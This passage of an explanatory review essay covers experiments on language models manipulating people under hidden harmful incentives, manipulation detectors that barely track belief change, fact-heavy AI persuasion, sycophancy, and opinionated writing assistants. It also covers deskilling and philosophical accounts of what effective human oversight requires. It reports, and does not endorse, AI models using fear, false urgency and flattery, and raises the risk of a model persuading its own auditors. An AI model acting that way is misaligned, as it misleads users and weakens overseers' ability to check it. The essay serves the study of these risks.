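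The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the explicit group's replies and in 8.8% of the non-explicit group's. Yet on policy questions the two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs or actions. People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting.

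This evidence shows that the frequency of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to their success, but it does not show that the tactics have no effect. The explicit instructions produced significantly more belief change on one measure in finance and on both in health, where the researchers did not count tactics. The counts are also uncertain, because the language model that identified the tactics was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

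### Hidden incentives that detectors do not track

Shen and colleagues studied more everyday requests for advice. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who chose a question such as whether to start investing and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In four of the six conditions, the model had a set of manipulative tactics and a hidden incentive that was either harmful or beneficial to the user. A harmful incentive might be to make a lonely user dependent on the chatbot. The other two conditions had no hidden incentive. The study tested each version (harmful, beneficial or no incentive) with and without giving the model a personal profile of the user.

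Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief, which is an indication of the effect of manipulation. The average change in ratings, about 16 points, does not measure that effect because it covers all six conditions and movement in either direction.

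The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four published frameworks for detecting manipulation or assessing persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Shen and colleagues do not conclude that the detectors fail to recognise manipulative language, which is their job. Such language doesn't always change a reader's mind, and a subtle message can change it without triggering a detector. The test was also somewhat hard on the detectors because it used the size of the change regardless of direction, so someone who noticed the manipulation and reacted against it counted the same as someone who was persuaded.

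Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict a person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, but typical errors were still around 20 points. An overseer who relied on such tools to read transcripts could find manipulation in conversations that changed nobody's mind and miss conversations that had a large effect.

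Better information about the system's tactics can protect people. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden incentive, and showed about half of them live labels that exposed its tactics and aims. People who saw the labels moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't. This fits the view that secrecy matters, though the labels also explained the possible harm as well as removing the secrecy.

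The labels came from the plan that the manipulative model produced before each reply. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text instead, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with either. A company trying to protect its users from someone else's chatbot would not have access to the plan.

### What prompted manipulation shows about ordinary use

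These experiments show what a company, a campaign or a fraudster could do by giving such a model a hidden goal, but not how often chatbots manipulate people when nobody has given them one. King similarly notes that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

The 8.8% figure for the non-explicit group is closer to ordinary use, but that model still had a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues also simulated conversations in which they told the model to help a person reach a decision, with a second language model playing the person. They found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% in simulations of the non-explicit condition and 64.5% in simulations of the explicit condition. An assistant that simply tries to help therefore seems to use these tactics rarely. However, the simulations covered only public policy, and the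 researchers did not look for flattery.

The experiments could also underestimate the danger. Participants had one short conversation about a low-stakes question, and the researchers avoided topics on which bad advice might have done serious harm. Someone who confides in the same chatbot every day for a year gives it far more personal information to use. On the other hand, Smith and colleagues chose the eight statements on which people's beliefs had shifted most in the earlier study, so their 15.3-point figure is probably higher than usual.

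### Persuasion by factual argument

The strongest evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from experiments in which it argued mostly by presenting facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. On questions of British policy, they told the AI systems to persuade people by providing information. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

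Speed and length explain much of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

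This looks like rational persuasion, but inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, and these participants apparently could not scrutinise much of it.

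Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This last response is a mental shortcut, so under the third account of manipulation, a system that relied on it would be manipulating people even if every claim were true. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was rational.

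When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, but it can still influence a decision someone makes the same day.

Overseers often make decisions of that kind, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI system with the wrong objectives could persuade the people who audit it. Their participants were members of the public, not trained overseers. Knowing more about the issue gave only modest protection, as the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. An overseer can check claims before acting on them if she has time, but with 37 factual claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, she would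 have about 23 seconds for each.

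## How else do AI systems change what people come to know?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave a model a goal and measured how far the model moved people towards it. AI systems can also change what people know when nobody has set one. A summary can leave something out, a chatbot can agree too readily, and a writing assistant can suggest an opinion the writer had not considered. A tool can also do a job so often that people lose the ability to do it themselves. These influences can be hard to notice because they come with help people wanted.

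### What a summary leaves out

Search engines used to return a list of pages, and readers decided which to open and which to believe. Generative systems give a single fluent answer instead, and *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* argues that this hides the variety of sources behind it. The system selects some facts from a larger set, and a reader with little time mistakes them for the gist of the whole set. She then forms an opinion without weighing the other facts, even if they are further down the same page.

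Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this on 2,004 American adults. Each saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, while a control group saw just the results. The model wrote the summaries using only the headlines and snippets on the page, so the control group had access to the same information.

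On a six-point scale, the summaries of benefits raised people's opinion of the product or practice by 0.38 points, and they changed opinions most among people who knew little about the topic. The summaries of harms lowered people's opinion by 0.40 points and also shifted their intentions and support for policies by about a third of a point. The summaries of benefits had no reliable effect on intentions or policy support.

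Participants could not click on the results. They gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment measures how such summaries affect readers, not how often real search engines produce them.

### Agreement with what the user already thinks

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. For example, when a user mentions a hunch, the chatbot may offer examples that fit it, which the user then treats as new evidence.

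Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what this would do to a perfectly rational person. Suppose she has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h\*, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore her choice and draw its next example from the world. With enough examples, she would come to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, d₁, from those that h\* predicts. If she doesn't know this, she updates her probabilities as usual. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received, the result is:

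E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, the conversation does not change people's beliefs. But a person who keeps seeing examples that fit her guess becomes surer of it, whether or not it is true. This happens even if she is neither biased nor vain, as long as she assumes that the chatbot chose its examples impartially.

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play a version of a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence between rounds. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, but 2-8-14, which also fits the rule, shows her that the guess is wrong.

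| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm people's guesses. The choice of evidence appears to have mattered more than the tone, and flattery alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise players but gave it no instructions for choosing sequences, and 11.8% of those players found the rule.

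However, the game was abstract, and players could learn about the rule only from the chatbot. People who ask for advice in ordinary life have other information, and without a chatbot they might have considered only their own side of the question. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 people, who each faced ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing a sum with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk to an ordinary chatbot first or to talk to a more sycophantic version first.

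The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. The more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect but still did not make choices more extreme than having no chatbot. The chatbot probably moderated people's choices because even a lopsided list of arguments includes some that the user had not thought of.

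The two experiments used different comparison groups, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Batista and Griffiths compared the chatbot with unbiased evidence, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Sycophantic advice can be worse than unbiased evidence but better than no advice.

In two experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people felt more in the right about a personal conflict after a response from a sycophantic model than after one from a non-sycophantic model. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, this result does not show how people would have felt without consulting an AI system.

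### Suggested text and the writer's opinions

Writing assistants can influence people who have not asked for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

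*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) investigated how this happens by analysing 1,291 of those writing sessions and interviewing 19 new participants while replaying their sessions to them. When a writer paused for about two seconds, a suggestion appeared and she stopped thinking to read it. She then asked herself whether she agreed with it, which is easier than working out what she thought. If she accepted it, she often reworded it or added her own experience, and the idea became part of her argument. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Participants generally felt in control because they could always delete the text.

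Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97, and the odds of writing about it in their own words by 1.65.

Bhat and colleagues are right not to call these figures strictly causal, because the assistant continued what people had already typed. Someone who began writing about addiction would naturally see more suggestions about it. The study also assigned assistants at random, which gives firmer evidence. People given the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without AI. But this assistant was designed to express an opinion, and a more neutral one might have less effect.

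AI assistance also changes what readers believe about the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI, and 11,091 others rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. In the main study, writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their views, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI-assisted paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. Readers rated the same writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the writers used AI. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, but warning another group that AI could have this effect did not reliably make them edit more.

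In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a shift towards neutrality instead. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and extensive use of a language model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants with access to the model chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have relied on it most. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, always gave the model the writer's position, reasons or full paragraph, so it had an opinion to exaggerate.

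### When models learn from people whom models have influenced

Developers train language models on text that people write, and people now write much of it with help from language models. If writers adopt a model's ideas and publish them, later models may learn those ideas as if people had reached them independently. An opinion could then become more common with each generation of models without any new evidence for it.

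Researchers have measured several parts of this loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases where the system disagreed with them and 0.3% where it agreed, and the interaction increased their own bias. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics that readers rated.

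AI-written text has also entered the public record. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. A previous analysis had identified 21% of these reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. Those reviews gave scores one point higher on average than the rest and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Such reviews help decide which research gets published, and so what later researchers and models can learn from.

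None of these studies follows the full loop from one model through its users to a more biased successor. Batista and Griffiths's calculation covers only the smaller loop between one person and one chatbot. The larger loop remains an argument, made in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about hidden influences in AI development and the social forces that amplify them. The strength of the larger loop will depend partly on how developers select training text and how much people continue to write from their own observation.

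### Control over one's own beliefs

Philosophers use the term "epistemic agency" for people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that AI can weaken this control. In the paper's example, Claire grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior, but later learns that this belief has no scientific basis. AI could make it harder for her to give up the belief. Propagandists could use it to target her, and a personalised feed could omit dissenting voices without anyone intending it. AI could also make statistics so readily available that she relies on them instead of causal explanations. For instance, a correlation between skin colour and success in her society might seem to confirm her belief, even though it does not show what causes that success.

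Claire remains free to change her mind. Coeckelbergh compares her to a shopper in a supermarket whose layout steers customers towards certain products. Some philosophers doubt that people have voluntary control over their beliefs, but his argument requires only that people can step back from a belief and reflect on it.

A more serious difficulty is that AI could also help Claire. She could ask a chatbot for the evidence against her view, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to even a mildly sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Racism is much more deeply rooted than a leaning about an investment, so the experiment does not show how she would respond. But it does mean that Coeckelbergh's example cannot establish whether AI weakens epistemic agency overall, which is an empirical question.

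AI systems can also make people's beliefs more accurate while reducing their agency. Someone who believes whatever a very reliable system tells her may have more true beliefs than before but less control over them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people who hold a belief mainly because an AI system endorsed it. It distinguishes "automated" offloading from "assisted" offloading, in which the system supplies reasons and the person engages with them. Assisted offloading seems to leave more of a person's agency intact. Marchal and colleagues also worry that curiosity might fade if AI agents solved problems before people had put them into words.

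*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to whole societies. It defines "epistemic risks" as threats to people's collective ability to reason, form true beliefs and keep their shared sources of information sound. The researchers identify three main mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, feedback loops, and cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a machine. They think these probably amplify one another, which seems plausible because people who no longer practise evaluating arguments could be easier to persuade. But experiments that isolate one influence at a time cannot show how strong the combined effect would be. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though not by default.

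### What happens when people stop practising

Cognitive offloading is a particular problem for oversight because people keep many skills by using them. When a system takes over a task, the people who used to do it get less practice. If their new job is to check the system, they may gradually lose the independent judgement that checking requires. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* concludes that better AI can make oversight weaker, because people hand more of the work to it. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

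That article is an opinion piece, but experiments support part of its reasoning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working alone. The most direct evidence from a profession comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

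*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations and found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those done before the software arrived and 22.4% of those done after.

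The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and the software may not have caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to the software's help and searched less carefully without it, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

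Learning with AI may have a different effect from switching to it later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors trained with detection software and doctors trained conventionally. Those trained with the software did better on quality measures. But the study had only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily account for the result.

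Neither study measured oversight, but their results bear on it because the software also misses growths, and a doctor can catch those only by seeing them herself. If she has become worse at finding growths unaided, she will presumably catch fewer of those the software misses. Patients might still be better off, because the software finds growths that doctors overlook. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials found such a benefit, although more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned it. A hospital could therefore detect more adenomas in total while its doctors became less able to catch the software's mistakes, and it might not discover this until the software began to fail.

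The World Economic Forum article recommends that professionals regularly practise without AI, as pilots do when they fly without autopilot. Radiologists could do this by reading a sample of head scans each month with the haemorrhage software switched off. Their results would also show the hospital whether they can still find the bleeds that the software misses.

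## What does an overseer need to know, and how much is enough?

A radiologist who can still find bleeds without help has part of the knowledge she needs to oversee the haemorrhage software. She also needs to know how the software fails and what she can do about it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs to do that. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

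### Power, self-control, intentions and knowledge

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is reporting problems to an employer who ignores them. Halting a whole production line is still a real option, even if the overseer would hate to do it.

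Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. A severely sleep-deprived person lacks it, and someone whose job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on may lack it too. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person could have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires and still make the outcome worse.

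An overseer has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This access is easy to disturb. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that usually help or hinder oversight, from training to time pressure. They link 14 of these to epistemic access and no more than eight to any of the other conditions.

Later researchers have put the account to practical use. For example, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs and screens.

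### What epistemic access includes

For the radiologist, the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues describe would include:

- **The system's state and limits.** She should know whether the software has analysed this scan at all, and that it misses many purely subdural bleeds.
- **The risk.** She has to recognise that this output may be wrong, and what could happen to the patient if nobody corrects it.
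- **The possible interventions.** She may be able to disregard a flag, move a scan up the queue, phone the emergency department or report a fault.
- **Their effects.** Disregarding a flag does not change the software, so the same mistake may happen tomorrow. Moving one scan up the queue delays the others.
- **The relevant norms.** She needs to know how long a patient may reasonably wait, and who should wait longer if two need her at once.

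Norms matter even more when an output could be unfair. Someone who oversees hiring software can know exactly how it works and still fail to recognise an unfair ranking of applicants if she doesn't know what fairness requires.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer knows enough if she can achieve her objectives, even if she is unsure about parts of the situation. A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague needs to know where the stop button is, but not why the arm is moving.

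They do not specify how much knowledge is enough in a given setting, and they regard this vagueness as a strength because one definition can then cover both robots and radiology. But a hospital cannot use the definition alone to determine whether its radiologists qualify. If their oversight fails, someone can always say afterwards that they did not know enough. Gaube and colleagues avoid this difficulty by judging oversight by its results, but a hospital that waits for results may learn too late that its overseers knew too little.

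### Is effectiveness responsibility plus good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues summarize their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, a hospital that makes its overseers effective also ensures that someone is morally responsible for dealing with the risk.

The formula follows from their definition of responsibility. They call a person morally responsible for something if she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of her situation, and self-control. The argument for the formula therefore depends on whether that definition is right.

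Philosophers usually accept that responsibility has a knowledge condition of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To be directly to blame, he plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance and its possible consequences. Some philosophers add that he must believe he has an alternative. These requirements resemble the overseer's list quite closely.

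He may lose that excuse if his ignorance is his own fault, for instance because he threw away the operating booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this kind of act a "benighting act", one that leaves a person unaware that what she later does is wrong. Most philosophers think blameworthy ignorance does not fully excuse the later act.

This is a problem for the formula. Suppose a radiologist skips the training for new software. She wants to protect her patients, but she misses a bleed because she doesn't know that some scans never reach the software. She seems responsible for the mistake and had fitting intentions, but she was not an effective overseer.

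Sterz and colleagues could reply that their formula covers only direct responsibility, for what a person does with sufficient knowledge at the time. That would answer the objection, but the formula would then leave out people who should have known better, and they are often the ones a hospital blames after an accident. Some philosophers would excuse many of these people, because they think a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she knew, at some earlier point, that she was doing wrong. On this view, a radiologist who skipped the training without realising that it mattered might not be to blame at all.

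Responsibility can also require less than knowledge. In a case by the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman puts arsenic in his wife's tea and she dies. He bought it from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, so although he believed it was real, he had no good reason to and did not know it. He is surely no less to blame for her death. A true belief therefore seems to be enough for blame. It is not enough for oversight, because an overseer who rejects outputs on a hunch may be responsible for every rejection, and even be right this time, without reliably reducing risk.

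The formula is more plausible in the other direction, since an effective overseer does seem to be responsible. If a hospital cannot fairly hold a radiologist responsible for a missed bleed because she had no way of knowing about it, then she could not have overseen the software effectively in that case.

### Someone who understands the system and can answer for it

A related account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" without saying precisely what it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions. The "tracking" condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The "tracing" condition is that at least one person involved in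 designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her, or react to her in other ways, for what the system does.

At least one person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the required knowledge, but none of them satisfies the condition. The same could happen in a hospital if the vendor's engineers knew which bleeds the software missed but the radiologist who signed the reports did not.

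Understanding what a system can do may be a lot to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the laws of war in the place where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether an enemy could take control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because official procedures require it.

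Tracing demands less than epistemic access in one respect. The person who understands the system may be a designer who never sees the case. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision, as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a pilot to check, before relying on a collision-avoidance system, that it will let her do what she ought to do. She depends on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and they have a duty to make it possible. A system could therefore satisfy the tracing condition even if nobody could have caught a particular error in time, so the condition is not enough for an overseer who has to prevent immediate harm.

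A person can also have meaningful human control over a system and use it for bad aims. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack may have this kind of control over the weapon. Sterz and colleagues would not call the commander an effective overseer, because the commander's intentions do not fit the role.

Both accounts are harder to apply to AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Over a week it declines a number of meetings, each for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The professor would object to this pattern if she saw it, but she could not notice it from any single refusal, and if she approved every message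 herself there would be little point in having the agent.

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer set out the agent's purposes, limits and values in advance, and specify when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect what it did and revise her instructions. This arrangement requires her to know less about each action but more about her own commitments. Knowing those commitments may be harder than it sounds, because people often discover what they care about only when someone disregards it.

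They also argue that she is answerable for what the agent does even if she is not at fault, because she had an opportunity to take precautions. This notion of responsibility is much less demanding than the one in the 2024 formula, although Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers. If a person can owe others an explanation for harm she could not have foreseen, the fact that she is answerable is little evidence that she knew enough to oversee the agent.

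### Whose knowledge reaches the overseer

Even a well-trained overseer may lack a fact that only someone else can supply. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) examine NarxCare, software that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for a patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. The method for calculating the score is not fully public, but the factors reportedly include criminal records, past sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which rural patients often have to make. In one study, 20% of the patients NarxCare flagged for apparently collecting drugs from several doctors and pharmacies had a cancer diagnosis.

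In another case, a hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition, because of her high score. She had no chance to explain her circumstances. The score later turned out to include medicine for her pet. She might have cleared this up quickly if someone had asked about the prescriptions.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe such cases as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. A high score suggests that a patient may be seeking drugs, so doctors believe her less when she needs to dispute it, even though her account is one of the few sources of evidence that the score is wrong. The tracking condition also fails, because the patient's reasons cannot influence the decision if nobody hears them. Some patients may stop speaking up as a result.

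Doctors are under pressure too. They can overrule the score, but if they prescribe opioids to a patient with a high one, they risk legal liability and even losing their licence. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, overruling is a real but very unattractive option, so a doctor who knows the score is wrong may still follow it.

Someone who listens to patients still has to decide whom to believe, because some people who want opioids will lie. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do not estimate how often testimony would correct a wrong score and how often it would discredit a right one. They think patients' testimony may matter less in radiology, where the scan supplies most of the information. Their argument is strongest where the person the system assesses knows something relevant that is missing from the data.

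### Feeling responsible for a crash

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how an overseer's freedom to choose affects her sense of knowledge and responsibility. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. In every flight, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled the participant to take over. She then saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

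A simulated AI assistant let participants choose from all six actions, four, two or only one, depending on their group. In the first nine flights, the assistant always left the correct action available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience one.

Afterwards, participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had known less and had done less to cause it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt or how often they chose correctly. Only the participants with a single action made better decisions, and their only choice was whether to accept it. Faas and colleagues reasonably ask whether the law should require a human overseer where performance improves only when that person has no meaningful choice.

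The experiment measured how much people felt they knew, rather than how much they actually knew, through their ratings of statements such as "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone". People who had followed nine correct recommendations had little reason to expect the tenth to fail, so their low ratings may have been quite accurate.

The ratings of responsibility are harder to defend. Nobody could have prevented the last crash by choosing a different action, but the people who had a choice felt more responsible for it. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, they were not responsible for failing to prevent it, because all their options were pseudo-options. Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but the last flight suggests that an apparent choice is enough. If so, an overseer's sense of responsibility is poor evidence that she has the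 power or knowledge her job requires.

### When does overriding a system reduce errors?

One way to judge whether an overseer knows enough is to count the errors she corrects and the errors she introduces. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer must distinguish the system's inaccurate or unfair outputs from acceptable ones.

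Suppose a system answers yes or no, and every error costs the same. Let e be the system's error rate. The overseer's detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that she rejects. Whenever she rejects an answer, the opposite answer replaces it. She therefore corrects a share H × e of all cases and spoils a share F × (1 − e). Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if:

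H × e > F × (1 − e)

In other words, most of the outputs that she overrides have to be wrong.

Suppose a system has an error rate of 5%, and its overseer catches 60% of its errors but also rejects 10% of its right answers. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 950 are right. She corrects 30 of the wrong ones, leaving 20, and makes 95 of the right ones wrong. The number of errors rises from 50 to 115. Even if she caught every error the system made, the 95 she introduced would remain.

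With a detection rate of 60%, she would do more good than harm only if her false-alarm rate were below H × e ÷ (1 − e), which is 0.6 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. If the system's error rate were 1%, the limit would be about 0.6%, so a person who improves the results of a poor system can make a good system's results worse.

People sometimes do worse with a good AI system's help than the system would do alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time. The participants were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all of the model's answers.

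Passing this test shows only that the person and the system make fewer errors together than the system does alone. Gaube and colleagues describe a stricter standard, "synergy", which also requires the two together to outperform the person alone. The stricter standard matters in a case like Geneva, where trainee radiologists were already better than the software at finding bleeds.

The overseer in the example has power and self-control, and we can assume that her intentions are excellent. She also knows enough to catch most of the system's errors. But she fails to reduce the risk, so Sterz and colleagues would have to say that her knowledge is still insufficient. The calculation shows that she lacks the ability to recognise when outputs are right.

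### Better knowledge or more caution?

An overseer could lower her false-alarm rate simply by overriding less often. Signal detection theory calls this a change in response bias and distinguishes it from a change in sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. A warning that the system makes mistakes may only make her more willing to reject its outputs, but knowing which outputs are likely to be wrong could raise her sensitivity.

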